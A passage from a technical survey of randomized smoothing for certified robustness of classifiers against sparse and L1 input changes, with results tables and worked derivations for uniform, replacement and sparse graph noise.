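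Vote shares vary across test images, so the theorem alone does not show which noise certifies more of them. Yang and colleagues trained networks at many noise levels, drew 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, and reported the best certified accuracy at each L1 radius.

| Data and noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| ImageNet, uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
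| ImageNet, uniform with stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform with stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

Stability training penalises a network when its predictions differ between a clean image and its noisy copy. Other noise distributions with cube-shaped contours matched the results of uniform noise.

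An L1 radius of 3 covers any change to three colour channels. Uniform noise therefore certifies about 33% of ImageNet images against such a change, and 43% with stability training. The discrete noise of Lee and colleagues reached 33.8% for three coordinates, so continuous noise is competitive when the number of changes is this small.

Much of the advantage of uniform noise seems to come from training. On a simple fully connected network, all three noises gave the same ordinary accuracy at the same standard deviation. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network, uniform noise gave higher accuracy than the other two, and on the newer Wide ResNet the gap was larger. When Yang and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the noise, so that it no longer acted on each pixel separately, the gap disappeared. Image networks apparently learn to classify images with uniform pixel noise more easily than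 images with the other two, which the geometric theory doesn't predict.

### A ceiling that falls with dimension

No noise can rescue the L∞ certificate. L1, L2 and L∞ belong to a family of distances in which L_k is the k-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵏ. Yang and colleagues prove that if a certificate uses only the vote share, its radius cannot exceed a constant times the smaller of 1 and

d^(1/k − 1/2)

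without making the noise useless for classification. For L1 and L2 this ceiling does not depend on dimension. For L∞ it is a constant times 1/√d, and for a 150,528-channel ImageNet picture 1/√d is 0.0026, less than one grey level.

The proof uses two requirements that any useful noise must meet. Inputs within the certified radius of each other must have noise distributions that overlap heavily, or the majority vote could change. Inputs at least one unit apart must have distributions that some classifier can tell apart, or smoothing would make the classes indistinguishable. The map from inputs to noise distributions must therefore roughly preserve distances, with the closeness of two distributions measured by their overlap. A classical result on the geometry of normed spaces shows that every such map badly distorts L_k distances when k and the number of dimensions are both large. The theorem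 also covers noise whose distribution depends on the input.

Gaussian noise already comes within a constant factor of the upper bound on the certified L∞ radius. Changing every coordinate by R moves the input an L2 distance of R√d, so the certified L∞ radius is the Gaussian L2 radius divided by √d. In the 784-pixel example, Gaussian noise certifies a radius of 0.026, about twenty times that of uniform noise with the same standard deviation. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also finds Gaussian noise more suitable for L∞ than the exponential alternative it considers. Hayes finds the same 1/√d shrinkage in a family of noises that includes Laplace and Gaussian.

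Yang and colleagues point out that a method could exceed the theorem's limit if it used more information about the classifier than its vote share. The theorem also concerns norms, and the L0 distance is not a norm, so the theorem does not directly limit certificates for sparse changes.

### Bounds from divergences

For many noise distributions, the regions of equal likelihood ratio are hard to integrate over. In 2020, Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues presented a general framework that avoids computing these regions. It uses f-divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. The best known f-divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

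Processing data cannot increase an f-divergence, so the base classifier's answers at x and x′ are no further apart in distribution than the noisy copies it receives. The certificate compares the largest divergence between the noisy copies of x and those of any permitted x′ with the smallest divergence that would allow the winning class to lose its majority. If the first is smaller, the prediction is stable.

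With Gaussian noise of σ = 1, moving the input by a distance R produces a KL divergence of R²/2. If p = 0.9, changing the 90–10 vote into a 50–50 vote requires a divergence of 0.511, so the method certifies every R below 1.01. The exact radius is 1.28. The method's radius is smaller because its second step considers every distribution within the allowed divergence of the original copies, including many that no shift of the input could produce.

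The loss depends on the divergence. Hayes compared several divergences for Gaussian noise and found that the radius from total variation, which measures the non-overlapping mass, nearly matches the exact radius when vote shares are close to one half but falls below it at higher shares. For uniform noise, total variation gives the exact radius, since V in the cube calculation is the total variation distance.

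Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the hockey-stick divergences together recover the exact bound for any noise. Each one measures how much probability one distribution has in excess of a fixed multiple of the other's, and total variation is the case where the multiple is 1. These divergences are hard to estimate in general, so the paper used them only for Gaussian noise and relied on looser divergences for other noise. The first step also needs a separate derivation for each pairing of noise and adversary, but the framework works with any noise for which that derivation can be done. The experiments included audio as well as images.

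### L1 certificates without sampling

The certificate for uniform noise depends on a vote share that experimenters have to estimate. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaces this noise with a kind that lets them count the votes exactly.

For each coordinate between 0 and 1, their method draws a splitting point s uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least one half and corresponds to γ. If s is below 1, it splits the interval from 0 to 1 in two, and the base classifier receives the midpoint of the piece that contains the coordinate. If s is 1 or more, the classifier receives 0.5, which carries no information about the coordinate. Moving a coordinate by δᵢ changes the classifier's input only if s lies between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that any part of the input changes is at most the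 sum of these probabilities, so the L1 radius is the same as for uniform noise.

That sum is a valid bound even if the splitting points depend on one another, so Levine and Feizi draw one number and add a fixed offset to it to get each splitting point. Pixel values come in steps of 1/255, so only 510λ values of this number are needed, and the method runs the classifier once for each. At the highest noise level they tested, this takes about 3,100 evaluations instead of 100,000.

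This shortcut does not work with additive uniform noise. Adding the same random number to both coordinates leaves the difference between them at 0.6 for (0.8, 0.2) and at 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4), so a classifier that checks whether the difference exceeds 0.4 always separates the two inputs.

On CIFAR-10 the deterministic method certified 36% of images at L1 radius 4, compared with 27% for uniform noise. The gain came mainly from eliminating sampling error at moderate noise and mainly from the simpler input at high noise, because the base classifier has to learn to ignore only the value 0.5 instead of a wide range of numbers. At the highest noise level, the deterministic method took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44.

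Linking the splitting points weakens the guarantee against sparse changes. With λ = 2, one changed coordinate can still alter at most a quarter of the votes, but two can alter half, because the affected quarters can be disjoint. This can reduce a unanimous vote to a tie, so the required vote share of 0.9375 for two coordinates applies only when the noise is independent.

*Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) strengthens L1 certificates, without changing the classifier or the noise, by using the fact that altered images must also have pixel values between 0 and 1. With γ = 2 and p = 0.95, the overlap formula gives an ordinary L1 radius of 1.8. An adversary who can change each coordinate by at most 1 must spread the perturbation over several, which leaves more overlap and raises the radius to 2.09.

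*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* by Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) reports much higher L1 figures. "Laplace" in the title refers to an approximation method, not to Laplace noise. For uniform noise, the paper reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for ordinary smoothing with noise-trained networks. On ImageNet, the figures at the same radii are 71.6% and 49.9%, compared with 53.6% and 30.8% for ordinary smoothing.

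However, the new method approximates the network near x by a linear function and uses this to derive an approximate distribution of the network's class probabilities under noise. It then samples from that distribution instead of counting the base classifier's votes on noisy copies. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not approximation error. The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise, and Lin and colleagues leave other types of noise to future work.

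The networks behind the new figures were not trained on noise. When Lin and colleagues counted real votes for networks trained without noise, uniform smoothing certified 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The 86.1% is an estimate from a model of the network, so it does not establish certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier.

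## Random replacement noise for discrete inputs

Replacement noise overwrites coordinates with random values instead of adding to them, so the size of a change to a coordinate doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues designed it for discrete inputs.

### The noise and its symmetry

Suppose each coordinate can take K + 1 values: two for a black-and-white pixel (K = 1), or 256 for a colour channel (K = 255). The noise treats every coordinate separately. It keeps the current value with probability α and changes it to each of the K other values with probability

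β = (1 − α)/K.

With α = 0.2, a colour channel keeps its value 20% of the time and otherwise takes one of the 255 other levels, each with probability 0.0031. These probabilities don't depend on the order of the values, so a black pixel is as likely to turn white as dark grey. The same noise therefore works for symbols with no natural order, and Lee and colleagues give the example of a hand of five playing cards.

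The useful range of α depends on how many values each feature can take. For binary data, α has to exceed one half, because at one half every noisy copy is a string of fair coin flips, whatever the input. With 256 values, α can be much lower, because even at α = 0.1, where the noise overwrites nine channels in ten, the original level is still 28 times as likely as any other particular level.

Lemma 4 of Lee and colleagues gives the symmetry described earlier, that the worst-case vote share ρ(p) is the same function, ρ_r, for every pair of inputs that differ in exactly r coordinates. Certifying robustness to a change in one channel from level 90 to 91 is therefore as hard as certifying robustness to a change from 0 to 255.

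Replacement noise also differs from uniform noise in that every input can produce every noisy copy, so the likelihood ratio is never zero or infinite. A class with a vote share of exactly 1 must win on every possible copy, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, its vote share is then 1 at every other input too. For the same reason, the required vote share stays below 1 for every r. In practice, sampling limits what can be certified, because even when all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same class, an experimenter can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993.

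### Counting the noisy copies

To apply Lemma 2, one needs regions of equal likelihood ratio and the probability of landing in each. Lee and colleagues label each copy z with two numbers. The first, u, is the number of places where z differs from x, and the second, v, is the number of places where it differs from x′. The copy arises from x with probability α^(d−u) β^u and from x′ with probability α^(d−v) β^v, so its likelihood ratio is

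(α/β)^(v−u).

The region L(u, v; r) contains all copies with the same u and v. Since these copies are all equally likely to arise from x, the clean mass of the region is the number of copies in it times α^(d−u) β^u. The altered mass is the same number times α^(d−v) β^v. Lemma 5 gives the number of copies. For u no larger than v, it is the sum over i of

[ r! / ((u−i−j)! (v−i−j)! j!) × (K−1)^j ] × [ (d−r)! / ((d−r−i)! i!) × K^i ],

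where j = u + v − 2i − r, and i takes every value for which none of the factorials has a negative argument. Exchanging u and v leaves the count the same, which covers the remaining cases.

The second bracket concerns the d − r coordinates on which x and x′ agree. Suppose z has a new value in i of them. There are (d−r)!/((d−r−i)! i!) ways to choose these coordinates, and each can take any of K new values. Every such coordinate adds one to both u and v.

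The first bracket concerns the r coordinates that the adversary changed. At each of these, z matches x, matches x′, or has a third value. Let j be the number of coordinates with a third value. Then z matches x′ at u − i − j coordinates, the remaining places where it differs from x, and matches x at v − i − j. The factorials count the ways to divide the r coordinates into these three groups, and (K−1)^j counts the ways to assign the third values. The group sizes must sum to r, which determines j.

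For binary data a third value doesn't exist. The factor (K−1)^j is then zero unless j = 0, when it is 1.

Suppose each of three coordinates can be 0, 1 or 2, so that K = 2, and let x = (0, 0, 0) and x′ = (1, 1, 0). For u = v = 2, the sum has two terms. When i = 0, the last coordinate stays 0 and the first two must both be 2, which gives only (2, 2, 0). When i = 1, the last coordinate becomes 1 or 2, and one of the first two agrees with x and the other with x′. This gives 2 × 2 = 4 copies: (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 2), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 2). The region therefore contains five copies.

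With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the full count for this example is as follows.

| Likelihood ratio | Pairs (u, v) | Copies | Clean mass | Altered mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | (0, 2), (1, 3) | 3 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (1, 2), (2, 3) | 6 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1 | (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) | 9 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1/3 | (2, 1), (3, 2) | 6 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 1/9 | (2, 0), (3, 1) | 3 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

### Computing the required vote share once

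Lemma 2 gives the guaranteed share at x′ as a function of the vote share p. To get the required vote share, Lee and colleagues set the guaranteed share to one half and solve for p.

The algorithm sorts the regions from the highest likelihood ratio to the lowest and adds up their clean and altered masses. When a region would take the altered total past one half, the algorithm includes just enough of that region to reach one half and returns the clean total. In the three-coordinate example, the first three rows of the table give an altered total of 0.40 and a clean total of 0.88. Taking the remaining 0.10 of altered mass from the next row adds 0.10/3 = 0.033 of clean mass, so the required vote share for r = 2 is 0.913.

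This number depends only on α, K and r, so one precomputed list of thresholds serves every image and every network.

For ImageNet, however, the precomputation is very slow. The input has d = 150,528 coordinates, and counting the copies in all regions takes a number of steps proportional to d³. There are at most (d + 1)², or 23 billion, regions, but most are empty. If two inputs are at distance r from each other, their distances to any given copy differ by at most r, so at most (2r + 1)(d + 1) regions contain any copies, or about 450,000 for r = 1.

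The probabilities are also too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A typical noisy ImageNet picture has a probability with hundreds of thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Working with logarithms would avoid this problem but introduce rounding errors that nobody can bound, so the resulting certificate would no longer be a proof. Lee and colleagues instead choose α as a whole number of hundredths and multiply every coordinate's probabilities by 100K, which turns them into integers. With this scaling applied across all coordinates, one half becomes an integer of more than 660,000 digits. Where the algorithm has to divide, it rounds the required vote share up by no more than about 10⁻²⁰. The guarantee remains valid because rounding up can only cause a certificate to be withheld.

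For 784-pixel black-and-white images, the calculation takes less than a second. For ImageNet, it took about four days for each combination of α and r. Covering five values of α and seven radii would therefore take about 140 days on one processor, although the runs are independent and can be done in parallel. Lee and colleagues published the resulting thresholds with their trained networks so that others wouldn't have to repeat the calculation. Bojchevski and colleagues later reduced the four days to 2.5 milliseconds by grouping the copies differently.

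### Why rounding helps

For binary inputs, replacement noise can be compared directly with Gaussian noise, because rounding each copy of the input with Gaussian noise to zeros and ones produces replacement noise with α = Φ(0.5/σ). For example, α = 0.8 corresponds to a σ of about 0.594.

| Changed bits r | Required vote share, replacement noise | Required vote share, matching Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
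| 1 | 0.87500 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 0.991 |
| 3 | 0.99219 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.99275 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.99699 | 0.99992 |
| 6 | 0.99901 | 0.99998 |
| 7 | 0.99970 | above 0.99999 |

For example, when r = 2, a noisy copy has both original bits with probability 0.64 under the clean input and 0.04 under the altered one. Exactly one bit differs from the original with probability 0.32 under either input, and both differ with probability 0.04 under the clean input and 0.64 under the altered one. The first two groups total 0.96 under the clean input and 0.36 under the altered one. The remaining 0.14 needed to reach 0.5 under the altered input comes from the last group, where the ratio of clean to altered probability is 1/16. This adds 0.00875 to the clean total, so the required clean probability is 0.96875.

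Lee and colleagues prove that the replacement certificate is never weaker than the Gaussian one when the base classifier receives only rounded values. Any classifier h of rounded copies is also a classifier of Gaussian copies, since it can round them first and then apply h. These classifiers are therefore a subset of all classifiers of Gaussian copies. The Gaussian certificate takes the minimum vote share at x′ over the whole set, while the replacement certificate takes it only over the subset, so the replacement minimum cannot be lower.

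Restricting the classifier to rounded inputs rules out the worst classifier for Gaussian noise. Suppose the adversary changes one bit from 0 to 1. At the required vote share of 0.954, the worst classifier returns the winning class whenever the noisy bit is below 1, so it gives different answers for 0.9 and 1.1. A classifier that receives only the rounded bit must give the same answer for both, because both round to 1.

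A hypothesis test that uses the unrounded value can detect the alteration half the time with a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, compared with 12.5% for a test that uses only the rounded bit. Rounding removes information from both the adversary's best classifier and the real one. This may lower the real classifier's vote share, so only an experiment can show whether rounding is worthwhile.

### Results on handwritten digits

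Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after turning every pixel black or white. They trained a small four-layer network on copies with replacement noise at α = 0.8 and a second with the same architecture on copies with the matching Gaussian noise. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the vote share from 100,000 noisy copies, using a lower bound with 99.9% confidence.

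The first network qualifies for both certificates, since its noisy inputs are the same as rounded Gaussian copies.

| Radius in pixels | Replacement network, replacement certificate | Replacement network, Gaussian certificate | Gaussian network, Gaussian certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 55.7% | 70.1% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 27.2% | 46.4% |
| 4 | 52.4% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
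| 5 | 35.7% | 2.1% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 9.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average radius | 3.456 | 1.799 | 2.378 |

The average radius counts misclassified images as zero, so it equals the sum of the certified accuracies over all radii. In the two Gaussian columns, the five non-zero entries add up to the average, apart from rounding. In the replacement column, the seven entries add up to 3.414, and images with certified radii above seven account for the remaining 0.042.

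The first two columns describe the same votes under different thresholds. For example, the Gaussian certificate for two pixels and the replacement certificate for three require almost the same vote share, 0.991 and 0.992, and they cover 55.7% and 53.9% of the images. Certified accuracy hardly falls between three and four pixels because the required share rises only from 0.99219 to 0.99275, and few images have a vote share between these values. It falls much more between two and three pixels because the required share rises from 0.969 to 0.992, and many images have vote shares in that range.

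The last two columns apply the same thresholds to different networks. More of the Gaussian network's vote shares pass a given threshold because its unrounded inputs are easier to classify. For example, 88.4% of images pass the one-pixel threshold, compared with 83.0% for the network that receives rounded values. The lower thresholds that come with rounding more than make up for this loss.

At larger radii, the Gaussian thresholds become difficult or impossible to confirm by sampling. Certifying five pixels requires all 100,000 noisy copies to receive the same label, because a single exception lowers the confidence bound too far. Six pixels cannot be certified even if every copy receives the same label. Replacement noise can certify seven pixels with up to 13 exceptions.

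Lee and colleagues chose a noise level of α = 0.8 from seven values between 0.72 and 0.96 because it gave the best average radius on validation images under the Gaussian certificate, so the choice did not favour replacement noise. Another value might have suited the replacement certificate better.

### How much the certificate leaves out

The exhaustive search described earlier shows how quickly the gap between the replacement certificate and true robustness grows. Allowing the adversary to change a second pixel lowered the smoothed classifier's true robustness by 2.8 percentage points, but its certified accuracy by 14.7 points.

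When two pixels change, the certificate has to allow for a peculiar worst-case classifier. At the required vote share of 0.96875, this classifier's output depends only on the two pixels, out of 784, that the adversary attacks. It returns the winning class on every copy unless the noise has flipped both of those pixels, in which case it returns that class only 22% of the time.

Such a classifier is fragile to changes in only one of a digit's 306,936 pairs of pixels. If the adversary changes a pair that includes only one of those two pixels, the vote share falls to 0.875, and if the pair includes neither, it doesn't fall. For a real network to be as fragile as the certificate allows, nearly all its losing votes would have to come from copies in which the noise flipped one particular pair. A network that makes its mistakes on many different copies is much more stable than a certificate based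 on its vote share can guarantee. Lee and colleagues conclude that tighter certificates need assumptions about the classifier, such as the tree structure they go on to use.

### ImageNet and the choice of α

For ImageNet, Lee and colleagues trained one ResNet-50, a widely used image network, at each of five values of α. They tested every hundredth picture in the validation set, 500 in all, and compared the results with those of the Gaussian-trained networks that Cohen and colleagues had released. The radius counts changed colour channels rather than whole pixels.

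| Radius in channels | Replacement noise, best α | Gaussian noise, best σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% | 37.2% |
| 2 | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| 6 | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| 7 | 17.6% | 13.8% |

The lead shrinks from 16.6 percentage points (83 pictures) at one channel to 3.8 points (19 pictures) at seven, so the test gives weaker evidence about which noise is better at seven channels.

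Each entry is the best result at that radius, and no single network achieves all of them. The table below gives the results for each noise level, with ordinary accuracy in the radius 0 column.

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 41.2% | 38.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 27.4% | 23.4% | 0% | 0% |
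| 0.2 | 52.4% | 44.8% | 39.4% | 27.0% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 19.0% | 17.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 24.8% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

Anyone deploying a smoothed classifier must choose one value of α. With α = 0.4, the classifier has high accuracy and good protection against one changed channel, but no certificate for four. With α = 0.2, it retains certificates for seven changed channels, but its ordinary accuracy is 12.6 points lower.

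Certified accuracy falls in uneven steps, and the required vote shares show why.

| α | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9990 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.4 | 0.898 | 0.9980 | 0.9991 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.797 | 0.9962 | 0.9974 | 0.9986 | 0.9997 |
| 0.2 | 0.697 | 0.854 | 0.979 | 0.9949 | 0.9962 |
| 0.1 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.761 | 0.830 | 0.893 |

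For a single changed channel and α of at most one half, the requirement is 0.5 + α − β. The worst classifier first returns the class on copies that keep x's level in that channel, which have probability α at x and β at x′. It then returns the class on some of the copies in which the channel has a third level. These are equally likely from both inputs, so adding copies with probability 0.5 − β brings the total to one half at x′ and 0.5 + α − β at x.

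Such neutral copies become less likely as more channels change. Noise applied to x′ overwrites all r altered values with probability (1 − α)^r. While this probability is well above one half, the worst classifier can reach one half at x′ using mostly neutral copies, and the required vote share is moderate. Once it falls below one half, the classifier must also use copies that contain an altered value. The noise almost never produces these from x, so the classifier uses them only after nearly all the copies that x does produce, and the required vote share jumps close to 1.

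The jump comes at the second channel for both α = 0.4 and α = 0.3, because 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.7² = 0.49 are below one half. The probability falls clearly below one half at four channels for α = 0.2 and at seven for α = 0.1. After the jump, the requirement rises slowly for a while and certified accuracy is almost flat. At α = 0.4, certified accuracy is 35.6% for two channels and 33.8% for three.

That slow rise explains why the best α is 0.2 for two channels but 0.4 for three, where the required vote share is 0.9991. The network trained at α = 0.4 receives twice as many original values and classifies about a third of the pictures consistently enough to exceed that threshold. At α = 0.2, a vote share of 0.979 is enough, but fewer pictures reach it.

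### What has overtaken these results

The image results date from 2019, and other methods have since surpassed them. Later that year Levine and Feizi raised the median certified radius on MNIST from 4 pixels to 8 by hiding pixels instead of randomising them. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses no sampling and divides the pixels among separate models, so that changing one pixel can affect only one model's vote. Its largest median radius on MNIST is 13 pixels, but at that setting the ensemble classifies only 62% of the digits correctly.

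In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) describe Box-NN, a classifier that covers the input space with rectangular boxes and assigns a class to each, without any voting. The L0 distance from an image to a box is the number of coordinates that lie outside the box's limits, so certificates take little computation. Pal and colleagues report better certified robustness than earlier methods on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. They did not test larger images.

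Replacement noise is still in use. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply it to text by swapping words or word fragments for random ones from the vocabulary. Current implementations no longer need the regions L(u, v; r), because the likelihood ratio depends only on v − u. Many regions therefore share a ratio, and Lemma 2 allows them to be merged. The three-coordinate example has eleven regions but only five ratios, and ImageNet with r = 1 has roughly 450,000 regions but only three ratios.

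## Separate noise for zeros and ones, and a much faster computation

Lee and colleagues' calculation is slow for ImageNet because it counts how noisy copies can differ from x and x′ across all 150,528 channels. Bojchevski and colleagues showed that almost all of this counting is unnecessary. They also introduced noise that treats zeros and ones differently, which makes smoothing usable for graphs and other data that are mostly zeros.

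### Counting only the changed coordinates

Coordinates that the adversary does not change cancel from the likelihood ratio, so we can define each region using only the r changed coordinates and let the others take any value.

For binary data, let q be the number of changed coordinates on which the copy differs from x. Since q ranges from 0 to r, there are r + 1 regions. The clean mass of each region is the binomial probability of exactly q flips among r bits.

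When coordinates can take more than two values, the likelihood ratio depends only on the number of changed coordinates where the copy matches x minus the number where it matches x′. This difference ranges from −r to r, so there are 2r + 1 regions, regardless of the input's length or the number of possible values.

In the earlier example with three coordinates and α = 0.6, the full count covered 27 copies, but the two changed coordinates are enough to give the same masses. Both coordinates match x with probability 0.6² = 0.36, the clean mass of the region with ratio 9. The probability that one matches x and the other takes a third value is 2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24, the clean mass of the region with ratio 3.

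For seven changed channels in an ImageNet picture, this leaves 15 regions instead of as many as 2.3 million, which cuts the computation time from four days to 2.5 milliseconds. The certified accuracies match those of Lee and colleagues because the required vote shares are identical. The divergence-based certificate of Dvijotham and colleagues is also fast, at 28 milliseconds, but looser. It certifies 36% of images at one changed channel and none at seven, compared with 54% and 18% for the other two methods.

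The faster computation is essential for graphs. A graph with n nodes has an adjacency matrix of n² entries, in which a 1 marks an edge between two nodes. The older grouping can produce up to n⁴ regions, or about 6 × 10¹³ for a graph of 2,810 nodes.

### Why graphs need different noise

Cora-ML, a standard test graph, has 2,810 nodes representing machine-learning papers and 7,981 edges representing citations. Each paper has 2,879 binary attributes that record which words appear in its abstract. The task is to assign each paper to one of seven topics.

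Flipping 1% of the entries in the adjacency matrix adds about 79,000 false edges, counting each direction separately. That gives each paper about 28 false links, compared with an average of six real ones. This noise destroys the graph's structure, yet a flip probability of 1% is too low to certify much.

Word lists have the same problem in a milder form. A typical abstract contains about 51 of the 2,879 words. Flipping each attribute with probability 0.1 removes, on average, five of them and adds 283 false ones.

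Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two flip probabilities, p₊ for changing a 0 to a 1 and p₋ for changing a 1 to a 0. With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, the typical abstract keeps about 20 of its real words and gains 28 false words. Removing most of the 1s does less harm than adding many false 1s.

The adversary also gets two budgets: at most r_a additions, which turn a 0 into a 1, and at most r_d deletions, which turn a 1 into a 0. A certificate for an ordinary L0 radius r must cover every way of dividing r changes between the two. (Data with more than two values need a third budget, for changes from one non-zero value to another.)

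### Masses and ratios with two flip probabilities

Let q again be the number of changed coordinates on which the noisy copy differs from x. For a noisy copy of x, q counts the flips among r_a zeros, which flip with probability p₊, and r_d ones, which flip with probability p₋. The flips are independent but their probabilities can differ, so q has a Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the clean masses.

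A copy of x′ starts with the opposite values on these coordinates, so it differs from x wherever the noise doesn't change its value. This happens with probability 1 − p₋ for each added one and 1 − p₊ for each deleted one. The altered masses therefore follow a Poisson-binomial distribution with these probabilities.

The likelihood ratio is

η_q = ( p₊ / (1 − p₋) )^(q − r_d) × ( p₋ / (1 − p₊) )^(q − r_a).

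It depends only on q because flipping any changed coordinate, whether an addition or a deletion, multiplies the ratio by the same factor:

p₊p₋ / ( (1 − p₊)(1 − p₋) ).

If p₊ + p₋ is below 1, this factor is also below 1 and the ratio falls as q rises. The algorithm can therefore take the regions in the order q = 0, 1, 2, … without sorting them, and stop as soon as it reaches the vote share. If p₊ + p₋ equals 1, a noisy bit has the same distribution whatever the original bit was, and the ratio is constant.

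Now take a single coordinate with p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6.

| Change | Noisy bit | Clean mass | Altered mass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (1 to 0) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 40 |
| Deletion (1 to 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Addition (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| Addition (0 to 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

For a deletion, the worst classifier first returns the class whenever the noisy bit is 1. This gives it a vote share of 0.40 at x and 0.01 at x′. To reach one half at x′, it needs another 0.49 from noisy copies where the bit is 0, which adds 0.49 × 0.60/0.99 = 0.297 at x. The required vote share at x is therefore 0.697.

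For an addition, the copies with a 0 have a total probability of 0.60 at the altered input, which is enough to cover the 0.5 needed. These copies are 1.65 times as likely at x, so the required probability at x is 0.5 × 1.65 = 0.825. Symmetric flipping with probability 0.1 requires 0.944 for either an addition or a deletion.

| Changed bits | Deletions only, (0.01, 0.6) | Additions only, (0.01, 0.6) | Symmetric flipping at 0.1 |
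|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.825 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.990 | 0.9993 |
| 4 | 0.933 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 |
| 5 | 0.959 | 0.9995 | above 0.9999 |

One addition combined with one deletion requires 0.890. Two additions are the hardest of the three cases, so a certificate against any two changes requires the figure for two additions, 0.986. The requirement jumps between one addition and two for the same reason it jumps with replacement noise, because the noise erases both added ones with probability 0.6² = 0.36, which is below one half.

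### Results for attributes and images

Bojchevski and colleagues tested the noise on a graph convolutional network, which classifies each paper from its own attributes and those of the papers linked to it. They used a million noisy copies and 99% confidence. For each test paper, they found the largest number of deletions they could certify with no additions, and the largest number of additions with no deletions.

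| Noise on the attributes | Average radius, deletions | Average radius, additions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flipping at 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation that keeps 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| p₊ = 0, p₋ = 0.8 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The symmetric noise could not be much stronger, because 0.1 was the largest flip probability that left reasonable accuracy. Raising p₋ from 0.6 to 0.8 helps against additions as well as deletions, since the noise then erases an added word more often. This lowers the required vote share for one addition from 0.825 to 0.619.

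Setting p₊ to zero gives the best protection against deletions but weak protection against additions. Noise that only deletes can never produce an added word from the clean input, so any copy that still contains one must have come from the attacked input. With p₋ = 0.8, the noise erases all four added words with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify four additions.

These radii measure how stable predictions are, not whether they are correct, but ordinary accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between the sparse noise levels the paper compared for attributes.

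The paper also tested black-and-white MNIST digits, which have more black pixels than white. Lowering p₊ from 0.2 to 0.1 while keeping p₋ at 0.2 gave many more certificates against deletions and about as many against additions. The required vote share rises from 0.875 to 0.889 for one deletion and from 0.875 to 0.938 for one addition, so the improvement must come from the base classifier, which votes more consistently when the noise adds fewer white specks to the background.

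Computing the certificates for all the Cora-ML test papers took less than 25 minutes, or about 0.54 seconds per paper. Almost all of that time was spent running the network on noisy copies. The method also works for classifying whole graphs. On MUTAG, a collection of 188 chemical compounds, Bojchevski and colleagues certified a high proportion of the graphs with p₊ = 0.2 and p₋ = 0.4, which would be too much noise for a large citation network.

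### Why added edges are hardest to certify

Certificates are weaker for edges than for attributes, and weakest for added edges. One reason is that most nodes have few neighbours. The correct class of a paper with six citations may change if an adversary links it to a few papers on another topic.

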